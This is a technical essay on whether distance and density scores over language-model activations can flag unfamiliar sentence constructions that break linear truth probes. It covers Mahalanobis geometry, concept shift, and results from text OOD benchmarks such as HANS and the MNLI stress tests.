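Neither the neighbour score nor Mahalanobis distance has been consistently more accurate in comparisons. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that the neighbour score missed 55% of OOD images and Mahalanobis distance missed 87%, using the same standard classifier. On the newer models tested by Janiak and colleagues, the neighbour score missed slightly more, at 40.1% against 37.2% for Mahalanobis distance. On text, Hofmann and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.88 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.80 for the neighbour score when they applied them to the articles that a summarising model read, but 0.86 and 0.88 when they applied them to the summaries it wrote.

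Johnston and colleagues tested several of the scores on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, models of a size often used with probes. They trained each model to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned one set of names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned another. They fitted the scores to easy questions with names from the first set, then tested whether harder questions scored higher with names from the second set than with names from the first. The local outlier factor had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.82 and 0.74. The density from a normalizing flow reached only 0.58 on Llama. The flow was fitted to activations from the original model, before this training, so it did not describe the reference set closely.

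Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the local outlier factor and Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97. Both scores worked best where the activations of the two kinds of prompt were far apart. For a probe builder, choosing the layer and token therefore probably deserves more effort than choosing the scoring formula.

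## Theory: which changes a distance score can and cannot see

The city probe is trained on activations from plain affirmative statements, and a Mahalanobis distance is fitted to the same activations. A new sentence construction can move an activation outside the region the reference set covers. It can also change which regions correspond to "true" and "false". Either change can cause probe errors, but the distance responds only to the first. How well the distance tracks the errors therefore depends on geometry, and we can work out much of this with simple arithmetic.

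### Far from the data and still confident

Suppose "The city of Paris is in France" has an activation x with a probe score of 3, and so a probability of 0.95. Let u be any vector at right angles to w, so that w·u = 0. Then

w·(x + u) + b = w·x + b = 3

and the probability stays at 0.95 however long u is. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 independent directions have this property. A displacement of 100 standard deviations along one of them adds about 10,000 to the squared Mahalanobis distance and nothing to the probe's score. Along w itself, confidence grows with distance: a score of 6 gives 0.998 and a score of 12 gives 0.999994, even if no training statement ever scored above 4.

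*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a general version for ReLU networks. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. An input that is scaled up far enough stays inside one region, and as it is scaled further, the confidence in some class tends to 1 for almost every starting direction. A linear probe is the simplest case, with a single region. Rejecting low-confidence answers does not help, because these answers have high confidence, and neither does dividing all the scores by a constant.

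Some classifiers avoid high confidence in the known classes far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from each training example. Hein and colleagues show that such a network's predicted class probabilities become nearly equal far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to an ordinary network, and this class provably dominates the original ones far from the data.

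The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but activations come from real sentences and can't be scaled at will. It shows that the probe has no built-in check on its confidence as activations grow, but it doesn't show that sentences often produce activations that extreme. A distance score provides that check because it grows in every direction, including the 4,095 that the probe ignores.

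### A small change among 4,096 directions

Counting every direction adds noise to the score. If the familiar activations follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance, their squared distance is a sum of d squared standard normal variables. This sum has mean d and variance 2d, so for d = 4,096 its mean is 4,096 and its standard deviation is 90.5.

Now suppose that negating the city statement moves its activation by 5 standard deviations along one direction. Anyone who measured that direction alone could separate the two groups almost perfectly. But the squared distance rises by only 5² = 25 on average, to 4,121, which is well within the ordinary spread. If a shift adds δ² to the squared distance, the variance becomes 2d + 4δ², and treating both groups as normal gives

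AUROC ≈ Φ(δ² / √(4d + 4δ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Shift | Dimensions scored | Added to squared distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations along one direction | 4,096 | 25 | 0.58 |
| 5 standard deviations along one direction | 20, including that direction | 25 | 0.97 |
| 15 standard deviations along one direction | 4,096 | 225 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 standard deviations along every direction | 4,096 | 256 | 0.97 |

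With a false alarm rate of 5%, the flag would catch about 9% of the negations in the full space and about 88% in the 20-dimensional one. Estimating the covariance makes the negations harder to detect. With 8,192 reference activations, the shift adds about 50 to the squared distance instead of 25, but the standard deviation of the squared distance grows to about 256, and the AUROC falls to about 0.55.

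The last row of the table bears on whether these scores detect syntax. A change of topic or genre replaces many words at once and plausibly shifts activations slightly in many directions, while a negation adds one word. If the negation's effect is concentrated in a few directions, full Mahalanobis distance will detect topic and genre much better than syntax because of the arithmetic alone. Only measurement can show whether the effects of real constructions are that concentrated.

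Scoring fewer directions may not help, because PCA can drop the one that negation uses. Suppose the average variance is 1 and the standard deviation along the negation direction is 0.1. A shift of 5 standard deviations then moves the activation by only 0.5. PCA drops this low-variance direction, the AUROC falls to 0.5, and the builder has no way of noticing. The nearest-neighbour score does little better because it does not rescale the directions. The squared Euclidean distance between two familiar activations is about 8,192, and the shift adds only 0.25.

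In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a good choice of directions could improve detection. For image classifiers trained on ImageNet, they ran PCA on familiar and OOD images together and kept the number of components that worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the method needs the OOD images in advance, and in one vision model the components that worked best for one OOD collection made detection of the others worse. Similarly, tuning the score on negations could make it better at detecting negations but worse at detecting conditionals. Adding those negations to the probe's training data seems a better use of them.

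Li and colleagues also identify a limit that no choice of directions can remove. Even a linear classifier trained directly on familiar and OOD features made errors on hard collections. In a smaller experiment, a network was trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which requires little information about what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Language models probably have less of this problem, because predicting the next word requires keeping track of a "not". But that information may not be in the activation that the score uses.

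Averaging over ten tokens shrinks a shift of 5 standard deviations in one token to 0.5. If the tokens vary independently, their average also varies less, so the shift equals 1.6 standard deviations of the average and adds 2.5 to the squared distance instead of 25. Even in the favourable 20-dimensional space, the AUROC drops from 0.97 to 0.60. If the tokens vary together, the shift adds only 0.25 and the AUROC is 0.51.

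Reading only the last token avoids the averaging, but the score can then detect a construction only if it changes the activation at that token. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested pairs of sentences that end in a full stop. At the embedding layer, before the model has mixed any information between tokens, all full stops look alike, and true and false statements are inseparable. A distance score computed there would miss negation, topic and every other difference between the sentences. Later layers carry information from earlier tokens to the full stop, and the score can respond only to that information.

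### When the same activation means the opposite

Up to here the unfamiliar construction has at least moved. Write the joint distribution of activations x and labels y as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of activations, p(x), changes, but the relationship between activations and labels, p(y | x), stays the same. In a *concept shift*, p(y | x) changes. A pure concept shift leaves p(x) unchanged, so only the labels that go with the activations are different.

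The two-direction formula from Bürger and colleagues shows how negation could produce something close to a pure concept shift. Measured from a shared mean, the groups are centred at

- true affirmatives: t_G + t_P
- false affirmatives: −t_G − t_P
- true negations: t_G − t_P
- false negations: −t_G + t_P

True negations differ from false affirmatives only by 2t_G, so the two groups nearly coincide if the general direction t_G is short compared with the polarity-sensitive one.

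Suppose the activations in each group have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and t_G and t_P are perpendicular, with squared lengths of 0.5 and 1.5. The best linear probe for the affirmatives is then w = 2(t_G + t_P). As in the earlier example, it gives the average true affirmative a score of 4 and the average true negation a score of −2. Its AUROC is 0.98 on affirmatives but 0.16 on negations, so it gets most negations backwards. Yet the centre of the true negations is only about 1.4 standard deviations from the centre of the false affirmatives. In 4,096 dimensions, a score based on the distance to the nearest class mean separates negations from affirmatives with an AUROC within 0.01 of 0.5, which is close to chance.

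Real probes show the same reversal. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, Vicidomini fitted a truth axis to affirmative statements and got an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmatives and 0.079 on negations. The general direction, fitted to both kinds of statement, reached 0.954 on the negations. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found signs of concept shift in probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one dataset did much worse on others, but linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately still performed well. The activations therefore still contained information about correctness, and Stacey and colleagues conclude that the relationship between the two appears to change between datasets.

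No distance or density score can detect a pure concept shift. Any such score is a fixed function s(x) of the activation. Under a pure concept shift, familiar and new inputs have the same p(x), so s(x) has the same distribution for both, every threshold flags the same share of each, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Using the training labels to fit separate means for true and false does not change this, because the score is still a function of x alone. Only labels for some of the new inputs, or a signal from outside that activation, could reveal the shift.

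Negation is unlikely to be a pure case of reversal, because the activations for affirmative and negated sentences can also have different means. A distance score can detect that difference, but it would then be using it as a proxy for the reversal, and the size of one doesn't indicate the size of the other. Whether the activations overlap also depends on the layer and token. Two constructions that overlap at layer 8 may be far apart at layer 20, or at the word "not".

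### Large shifts that do no harm

Distance scores can also flag inputs on which the probe still works. Suppose a change of topic, from cities to enzymes, moves activations by a quarter of a standard deviation along every direction except w. This adds about 256 to the squared distance, which gives an AUROC of 0.97, but leaves every probe score unchanged. If the truth direction is the same for both topics, the probe is as accurate as before. The negation in the previous example added at most 2 to the squared distance but reversed most of the answers.

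In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews was 93.8% accurate on film reviews and 94.4% accurate on Yelp reviews of businesses. A density score, the perplexity of a language model trained on the film reviews, separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.987. A system that abstained on high scores would have withheld almost all the Yelp answers, even though they were slightly more accurate than the film-review answers. The paper isolates the cause in a simulation, where the optimal linear classifier gives zero weight to features unrelated to the label, but those features still affect a density score.

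Li and colleagues argue that a system should often generalise to shifts that leave the labels unchanged, rather than flag them. They also found that training an image classifier to be uncertain on a set of outlier images lowered its accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images.

### When detection is possible at all

These examples concern particular scores, but the problem is general. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that no score works against every kind of unfamiliar input, even with perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution. A score reduces 4,096 numbers to one, so many different activations share each value. An OOD distribution can rearrange probability among activations with equal scores without changing the distribution of scores, so the score cannot detect the difference.

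Activations with the same Mahalanobis distance form a shell around the mean. Familiar Gaussian activations in 4,096 dimensions nearly all have distances between 62 and 66. If every conditional landed on one small patch of that shell, with the same spread of distances, the AUROC would be 0.5. Comparing a hundred conditionals would reveal the pattern, but the flag must work on one input at a time. Another score could detect this patch but would miss other shifts, so comparing scores makes sense only for stated kinds of shift. The relative Mahalanobis distance, for example, relies on background text that is a guess about what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

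A slightly different question in learning theory is whether an algorithm trained only on familiar data can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector, given enough examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that it can't in general if familiar and OOD data may overlap. With standard models, it can fail even when the two never overlap. It can succeed under extra conditions, for instance when there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and each has a single detector that is close to optimal against every OOD distribution that might accompany it. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

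Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful. They confirm that a lack of overlap does not by itself make detection learnable, even if the number of examples needed may vary from case to case. A finite reference set is consistent with infinitely many familiar distributions, so the empty space between two affirmative activations might contain unsampled affirmatives or conditionals. But detection is learnable if a gap of at least a known width τ separates familiar from OOD data, or if the data do not overlap and one of the two densities is smooth enough.

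With a known gap, the method that Garov and Chaudhuri propose reduces to accepting any input within τ of a reference activation and flagging the rest. This is a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. The method can require an impractical amount of data, because covering a ball of radius 2τ with balls of radius τ takes at least 2^d of them, a number with over 1,200 digits when d = 4,096. Real activations presumably fill far fewer dimensions, or the method would never work in practice. The gap condition is the useful part for probe builders, who can check by experiment whether a gap separates plain statements from conditionals at a given layer and token.

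### Why high density does not mean familiar

A density model can rate unfamiliar inputs as far more likely than familiar ones, even though it is flexible enough that it could learn the shape of the reference set more exactly than a distance score can. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports this result for images. A normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave new CIFAR-10 photographs a score of 3.464 bits per dimension and photographs of house numbers 2.389, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Two other kinds of generative model also favored the house numbers. A flow trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely.

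Part of the explanation may be that, in high dimensions, the point of highest density can be far from where most samples lie. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, illustrate this with a standard Gaussian, whose density peaks at the centre although nearly all its samples lie at a distance of about √d. An activation at the mean has a squared distance of 0, about 45 standard deviations below the average of 4,096. Mahalanobis distance ranks it as the most familiar activation even though it is unlike the ones normally seen. Pulling every activation just 10% closer to the mean would lower the average squared distance to about 3,318. The AUROC would be close to 0, because the score would rank nearly all the altered activations as more familiar than the normal ones.

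Flagging unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones would catch this construction. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) uses this idea to test small batches of inputs. The test fails when the out-of-distribution inputs have likelihoods similar to those of the training data, as with a flow trained on faces and tested on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that typicality is the real issue. They argue that nobody would expect to draw an image of a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, so the true density of such images should be zero, and a perfect model would detect every one. On this view, the models' density estimates are wrong. Le Lan and Dinh reply in effect that even a perfect density can mislead, because density depends on the coordinates. By the change-of-variables rule that normalizing flows use, an invertible re-coding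 of the data lowers the density wherever it stretches space. For example, if two activations have densities of 0.4 and 0.1, a re-coding that stretches the space around the first by a factor of 8 and leaves the space around the second unchanged gives densities of 0.05 and 0.1. This reverses their ranking without losing any information.

The two arguments rest on different assumptions. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is above zero everywhere. Where the density is exactly zero, it stays zero under any re-coding. So a perfect density model can reliably flag unfamiliar constructions if they land where familiar ones never do, but not if the two overlap.

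When familiar and OOD data overlap, a density model that fits the familiar data better can be worse at detecting OOD inputs. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with familiar data centred at 0 and OOD data at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the familiar data flags values far from 0 on either side and gets an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred very far to the left fits the familiar data badly but gets 0.92, because it ranks inputs from left to right. Detection requires the ratio of the OOD density to the familiar density, and the reference set contains no information about the OOD density. Li and colleagues also found that detection in ImageNet features improved steadily as they replaced the fitted covariance with a cruder one.

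Mahalanobis distances stay the same when a linear re-coding stretches or rotates the activations, provided the builder refits the mean and covariance. Non-linear steps, such as length normalisation or the passage from one layer of a language model to the next, can change how inputs rank by distance. The choice of layer therefore affects which sentences count as unusual.

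## Comparisons of text collections: topic, genre and challenge sets

Most tests of OOD detection on text use two existing collections. Researchers treat one as familiar, fit a score to its training portion, and check whether texts from the other score higher than held-out texts from the first. This is easy and gives one AUROC per pair. But two collections usually differ in topic, genre, length, vocabulary and sentence structure at once, so a high AUROC doesn't show which of these differences the score detected.

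### What else changes between two collections

A difference in text length can by itself account for an OOD detection result. SST-2 and IMDB both contain film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and several studies treat one as familiar and the other as OOD. SST-2 reviews average 19 tokens and IMDB reviews 230 (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*), so counting tokens would be enough to tell most of them apart.

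Length can also make a score fail. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so it falls as the text gets longer. If each token contributes −4 on average, a 19-token review has a log-probability of −76 and a 230-token review −920. A model trained on IMDB therefore gives the short SST-2 reviews much higher log-probabilities than IMDB reviews. Udit Arora, William Huang and He He got an AUROC close to 0 with this score in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*.

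Text length can distort the scores of larger models too. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on posts from internet newsgroups. With the raw probability as the score, the 7B model had an AUROC of 0.008 against SST-2 and 0.755 against the much longer IMDB reviews. They then divided each text's probability under the original model by its probability under the fine-tuned one, which raised the AUROC to 1.000 for both collections. Length affects both probabilities, so its effect largely cancels. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance for a similar reason.

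Text collections that differ in topic or genre often differ in sentence structure too. *Understanding Out-of-distribution* (Adila and Kang, 2021) defines OOD texts as ones that differ from the training texts in both genre and sentence structure. In one of its comparisons, the OOD texts are sentence pairs from fiction, where the second sentence repeats the first but replaces a pronoun with a possible referent. If a score flagged these pairs, the comparison would not show whether it had responded to the genre or the repetition.

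Chen, Yang and colleagues distinguish three ways to build a pair of text collections. The two collections can share a task but come from different sources, such as tweets and Wikipedia comments that both have toxicity labels. They can come from one source but contain different classes, such as sports news and business news. They can also belong to different tasks, in which case nearly everything differs. Splitting one source by class comes closest to isolating topic, because genre and length stay roughly the same, but none of the three methods isolates syntax.

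*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) warns that researchers can spoil a split by class if they label a class OOD after the model has trained on it. That class is then part of the reference set, and the AUROC may reflect the leak instead of the quality of the score. A probe builder would make the same mistake by testing a score on conditionals while leaving some conditionals in the reference set.

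### Background features and semantic features

Arora and colleagues sort shifts by how they relate to the label the classifier has to predict. They assume that a text splits into semantic features φ_s, which correlate with the label, and background features φ_b, which are independent of it:

p(x) = p(φ_s) · p(φ_b)

For a sentiment classifier, "beautifully" is a semantic feature (φ_s) and "movie" is a background feature (φ_b). In a *background shift*, mainly φ_b changes, as when the reviews are about books instead of films. In a *semantic shift*, mainly φ_s changes, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers. The type of shift depends on the task, so a new topic is a background shift for a sentiment classifier but a semantic shift for a news topic classifier.

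The background features drop out of an ideal classifier's probabilities:

p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_s | y) · p(y)

A low-confidence flag should therefore detect semantic shifts but miss background shifts, while a density score should respond to both. The paper's simulation used 40 semantic features and 160 background features, with exactly known distributions. Confidence detected semantic shifts better than density did, because the unchanged background features diluted the density score. When the background features shifted instead, detection by density improved as the shift grew, but detection by confidence did not.

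Negation fits this scheme badly. If half the negated city statements are true, the word "not" alone gives no information about the label, so it counts as a background feature. But it also reverses which pairs of city and country make a statement true, and the scheme doesn't cover background features that change the meaning of semantic ones. Negation gets the same classification under the definition from Li and colleagues, who use "semantic shift" only for new classes, which the model cannot label correctly. "Paris is not in Australia" still has a correct label, so for a truth probe an unfamiliar construction is a background shift. Density scores should detect this kind of shift best, if the change is large enough.

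### Results on 14 pairs of datasets

For the density score, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, on the familiar texts and computed the perplexity of each new text. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, whatever the length of the text. Perplexity was compared with the confidence of a classifier, a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned on the same texts and their labels. Perplexity measures density over text, using the probabilities a model gives to words, rather than density over activations. These results therefore show which shifts a density score can detect, but Mahalanobis distance might behave differently on the same texts.

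Two of the 14 pairs were semantic shifts. One split a collection of news stories by category, with the five most common categories as in-distribution data and the other 36 as OOD. On this pair, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.602 and confidence had 0.789. The other split Wikipedia entries by class, and the AUROCs were 0.754 for perplexity and 0.888 for confidence.

The other 12 pairs were background shifts, and perplexity did better on 11 of them. With SST-2 film reviews as familiar and Yelp reviews as OOD, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with only 0.575 for confidence. The results also depended on which collection was familiar. SNLI and MNLI both consist of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. After training on SNLI, perplexity detected MNLI as OOD with an AUROC of 0.967, but after training on MNLI, it detected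 SNLI with an AUROC of only 0.757. MNLI draws on ten genres, and a varied reference set probably makes more texts look ordinary.

Comparing genres within MNLI is cleaner because the task and dataset stay the same. Arora and colleagues treated each of five genres (fiction, government reports, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel writing) in turn as familiar. Perplexity had AUROCs between 0.606 and 0.927, and telephone conversations were the easiest genre to detect whichever of the other four was familiar. The AUROCs for confidence stayed between 0.45 and 0.60. The classifier lost at most about 6 percentage points of accuracy on a new genre, so there was little reason for its confidence to fall. Perplexity responds both to the distinctive grammar of transcribed speech, which includes fragments and restarts, and to its distinctive vocabulary.

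The third detector was a logistic regression on word counts, which ignores word order. Unlike the other two, it was trained on examples of both familiar and OOD texts. The paper calls it an oracle and uses it to estimate the best achievable result. It scored at least 0.967 on all 12 background shifts and 0.996 on the Wikipedia classes, so most of the shifts that perplexity or confidence missed could be learned from word counts alone. On the news categories it scored only 0.720, lower than the classifier's confidence did, so its results aren't a true upper limit.

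These near-perfect scores also mean that most of the pairs can't test whether a detector responds to syntax, because a detector could do well on nearly all of them without any information about word order.

### HANS and the stress tests

Challenge sets come closer, because their designers target particular weaknesses of a classifier. HANS, a set of sentence pairs built from templates, exploits classifiers' tendency to predict that one sentence follows from another whenever the two share most of their words. In an example from Adila and Kang, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge, but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it uses the same words.

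Arora and colleagues used MNLI as the familiar collection for HANS and for six stress tests, which alter inference examples by rule. Some of the stress tests add a fixed phrase such as "and true is true". The researchers also tested IMDB reviews whose sentiment people had reversed with as few edits as possible.

| OOD set | What differs | Perplexity | Confidence | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
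| HANS | sentences from templates, high word overlap | 0.983 | 0.550 | 1.000 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | 0.445 | 0.605 | 0.999 |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | 0.424 | 0.617 | 0.998 |
| Length mismatch | the same phrase added five times to the first sentence | 0.196 | 0.516 | 1.000 |
| Spelling errors | misspelling in one word | 0.439 | 0.577 | 0.984 |
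| Antonyms | a word swapped for its opposite | 0.045 | 0.553 | 0.973 |
| Numerical reasoning | inferences about quantities | 0.275 | 0.758 | 0.997 |
| Edited IMDB reviews | minimal edits that reverse the sentiment | 0.535 | 0.637 | 0.775 |

The paper attributes the perfect or near-perfect detection of HANS to a background shift caused by its templates and syntax, but this doesn't establish which of the two mattered. The templates use a narrow vocabulary, and the word-count detector separated HANS from MNLI perfectly without any information about word order. Perplexity scores may also have depended on the vocabulary. The Negation test, which keeps the MNLI sentence and adds a clause containing "not", is consistent with this explanation, since perplexity did slightly worse than chance on it.

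Arora and colleagues compared HANS as a whole with MNLI, so their result of 0.983 is weak evidence that a density score detects syntax. Comparing "The judge was paid by the actor" with "The actor was paid by the judge" would settle the question, because word counts cannot separate the two sentences. So would comparing active and passive sentences from the same templates. Experiments on minimal pairs, which change only the construction, directly test whether a score detects syntax.

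The low numbers in the table have two causes. Adding one short phrase barely changes a score that averages over all the tokens. Repetition lowers perplexity, because a language model predicts a phrase more easily the second time. In the antonym test, the second sentence repeats nearly all of the first, so the score almost always ranks an OOD example as more familiar than an MNLI one (AUROC 0.045). Flagging unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones would catch many of these examples.

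Confidence failed on most of the same sets for a different reason. A classifier may rely on word overlap because that works on its training data. The challenge examples also have plenty of overlap, so the classifier stays confident even when it is wrong. A truth probe that relies on the association between Beijing and China would have the same problem with "Beijing is not in China".

### Distances between activations

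Arora and colleagues did not test distance scores on activations, and Chen, Yang and colleagues filled this gap in 2023. They used RoBERTa as the source of the activations, both before and after fine-tuning it to classify the familiar texts. Four pairs were background shifts (SST-2 with IMDB and tweets with Wikipedia comments, each in both directions), and four were semantic shifts, made by splitting collections of news and of requests to digital assistants. The average AUROCs were:

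| Score | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 0.655 | 0.778 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 0.743 | 0.610 |
| Mahalanobis, before fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbour, before fine-tuning | 0.927 | 0.787 |
| Mahalanobis, after fine-tuning | 0.723 | 0.885 |
| Nearest neighbour, after fine-tuning | 0.726 | 0.895 |

Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours performed similarly, but fine-tuning had a large effect, in opposite directions for the two kinds of shift. Most probes use a model without fine-tuning, and for these the table suggests that a distance score will detect a new source much better than a new topic within the same source.

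To find out why fine-tuning hurt, Chen, Yang and colleagues trained probes on RoBERTa's activations at successive stages of fine-tuning on SST-2. One probe predicted sentence length, and the other predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both became less accurate as fine-tuning went on, and detection of IMDB reviews declined too. The researchers also tried fine-tuning methods that preserve more of the original activations. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the distance score missed 81% of OOD texts after ordinary fine-tuning, 60% after the best of these methods, and 30% with the original activations. This supports the idea that detection relied on general linguistic information, but the difference in length between SST-2 and IMDB texts (19 tokens against 230) could explain much of the IMDB result even if word order played no part.

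The same problem affects an earlier experiment by an overlapping team. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2. The usual method takes the last layer's activation at a special token that stands for the whole text. They averaged over every token and every layer instead, and compared how well probes could read linguistic properties from the two kinds of vector. The average carried more syntactic information:

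- Accuracy at predicting the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree rose from 26% to 41%.
- Accuracy at identifying the main parts of a sentence, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, rose from 49% to 74%.
- Accuracy at detecting swapped neighbouring words rose from 75% to 88%.

But the average also carried much more information about length, with accuracy rising from 49% to 91%. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews rose from 0.699 to 0.976. For customer reviews of products, another background shift, it rose only from 0.755 to 0.823. On the split news collection it barely changed, from 0.834 to 0.838. Detection of background shifts improved when the activations carried more information about syntax, but we can't conclude from this that the score used the syntax.

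An IMDB review differs from an SST-2 review throughout, and an average over tokens keeps a difference that all the tokens share. This is consistent with the earlier point that an average hides a change in a few tokens, such as the one word that distinguishes a negated city statement from its affirmative version.

Unlike reviews, requests to digital assistants are short and alike in style. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise a set of user intents and treated requests with any other intent as OOD. On three collections, Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.984, 0.998 and 0.976, compared with 0.971, 0.993 and 0.953 for the same model's confidence. Even the confidence of a simple word-count classifier, trained without OOD examples, reached 0.915, 0.942 and 0.924, so vocabulary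 alone was enough for most of the separation.

Most of the distance score's mistakes were on requests close in meaning to familiar ones. In the collection with 150 kinds of request, the system supported sending text messages but not reading them, yet the score treated "read my friend's text message" as familiar. On another collection, some errors occurred because familiar test requests contained words that were absent from the training requests. Both kinds of mistake are consistent with a score that closely follows topic and vocabulary.

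Podolskiy and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, the means of the 150 classes were nearly at right angles and nearly equal in length, so the familiar requests took up only about 150 dimensions. OOD requests stood out in the remaining, low-variance dimensions. RoBERTa did not show this pattern before fine-tuning. Kamoi and Kobayashi's explanation for images therefore also applies to text, but perhaps only for models that have trained on the familiar classes.

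Data depth offers a way to avoid inverting a covariance matrix. It measures how central a point is within a cloud of points. Colombo and colleagues choose many random directions u and, for each one, find the share of reference activations on either side of the new activation:

depth(x) = average over u of min(share with u·xᵢ ≤ u·x, share with u·xᵢ > u·x)

A point at the centre of a symmetric cloud has half the reference set on each side in every direction, so its depth is 0.5. For a point well outside the cloud, many directions have nearly all the reference set on one side, and the depth approaches 0. Mahalanobis distance D can also be converted to a kind of depth, 1/(1 + D²). Scoring inputs by depth and averaging over layers raised the AUROC by about 3 percentage points over earlier methods, across 51,000 configurations of models, datasets, training stages and random seeds.

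The random directions tend to miss a narrow change. Suppose again that negation moves an activation by 5 standard deviations along one of 4,096 directions, and that the reference set varies equally along all of them. The shift along a random direction is typically 1/64 as large, or about 0.08 standard deviations, which hardly changes how many points lie on each side.

### Near and far shifts in larger models

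Most of these experiments used RoBERTa, which reads a whole text at once, whereas probes are usually applied to models that process text from left to right, such as Llama. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested the original LLaMA models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, using the last token's activation. They distinguished far shifts, where the OOD texts come from a different dataset and task, from near shifts, where the texts come from the same domain but belong to new classes.

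Without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.991 on the far shifts for every model. For the near shifts, half the types of banking request were familiar and the other half were OOD, and likewise for travel. On banking, the AUROC was 0.896 for the 7B model and 0.951 for the 65B model. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the distance score missed 57% of the OOD requests with the 7B model and 26% with the 65B model. Fine-tuning the 7B model on the familiar requests raised its AUROC to 0.958.

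A negated city statement shares its topic, its genre and almost all its words with the reference set. It is closer to that set than a question about a bank balance is to a request for a transfer, so the near-OOD results are the better guide but may still be too optimistic. The near-OOD comparisons also include some changes in syntax. One of the paper's examples contrasts "I would like to make a transfer" with "What is in my bank accounts?", which changes the subject and turns a statement into a question.

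Liu and colleagues also compared Mahalanobis distance with cosine distance, which depends only on the angles between activations. The two were about equally good with plenty of data. With one example per class, a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B reached an AUROC of 0.905 on banking with cosine distance, while Mahalanobis distance stayed at 0.5 because a single example has no spread to measure. Storing the 7B model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.991 to 0.955 with SST-2 as the familiar collection.

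Good results on unfamiliar requests may not carry over to harmful text. *Trust The Typical* (2026) fitted distance scores only to text embeddings of familiar examples and tested them on toxicity benchmarks. Nearest neighbours reached AUROCs of about 0.80 to 0.84, and Mahalanobis distance did worse. At a true-positive rate of 95%, false-positive rates typically exceeded 80%.

The gap between near and far OOD texts is even wider in the 2026 experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, who compared the two distances on a model trained to summarise BBC news. On casual dialogues, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.998 and nearest neighbours 0.988. On news articles from other publishers, CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the figures fell to 0.690 and 0.543. At a false alarm rate of 5%, Mahalanobis distance missed 92% of those articles and nearest neighbours missed 99%.

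On a second model, trained to translate English into French, no text collection was as easy to detect as the dialogues. Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours reached 0.933 and 0.943 on texts about computing, 0.745 and 0.715 on the Koran, and only 0.605 and 0.548 on legal texts. Hofmann and colleagues caution that results on particular datasets may be weak evidence of a detector's general ability, because most plausible OOD inputs remain untested.

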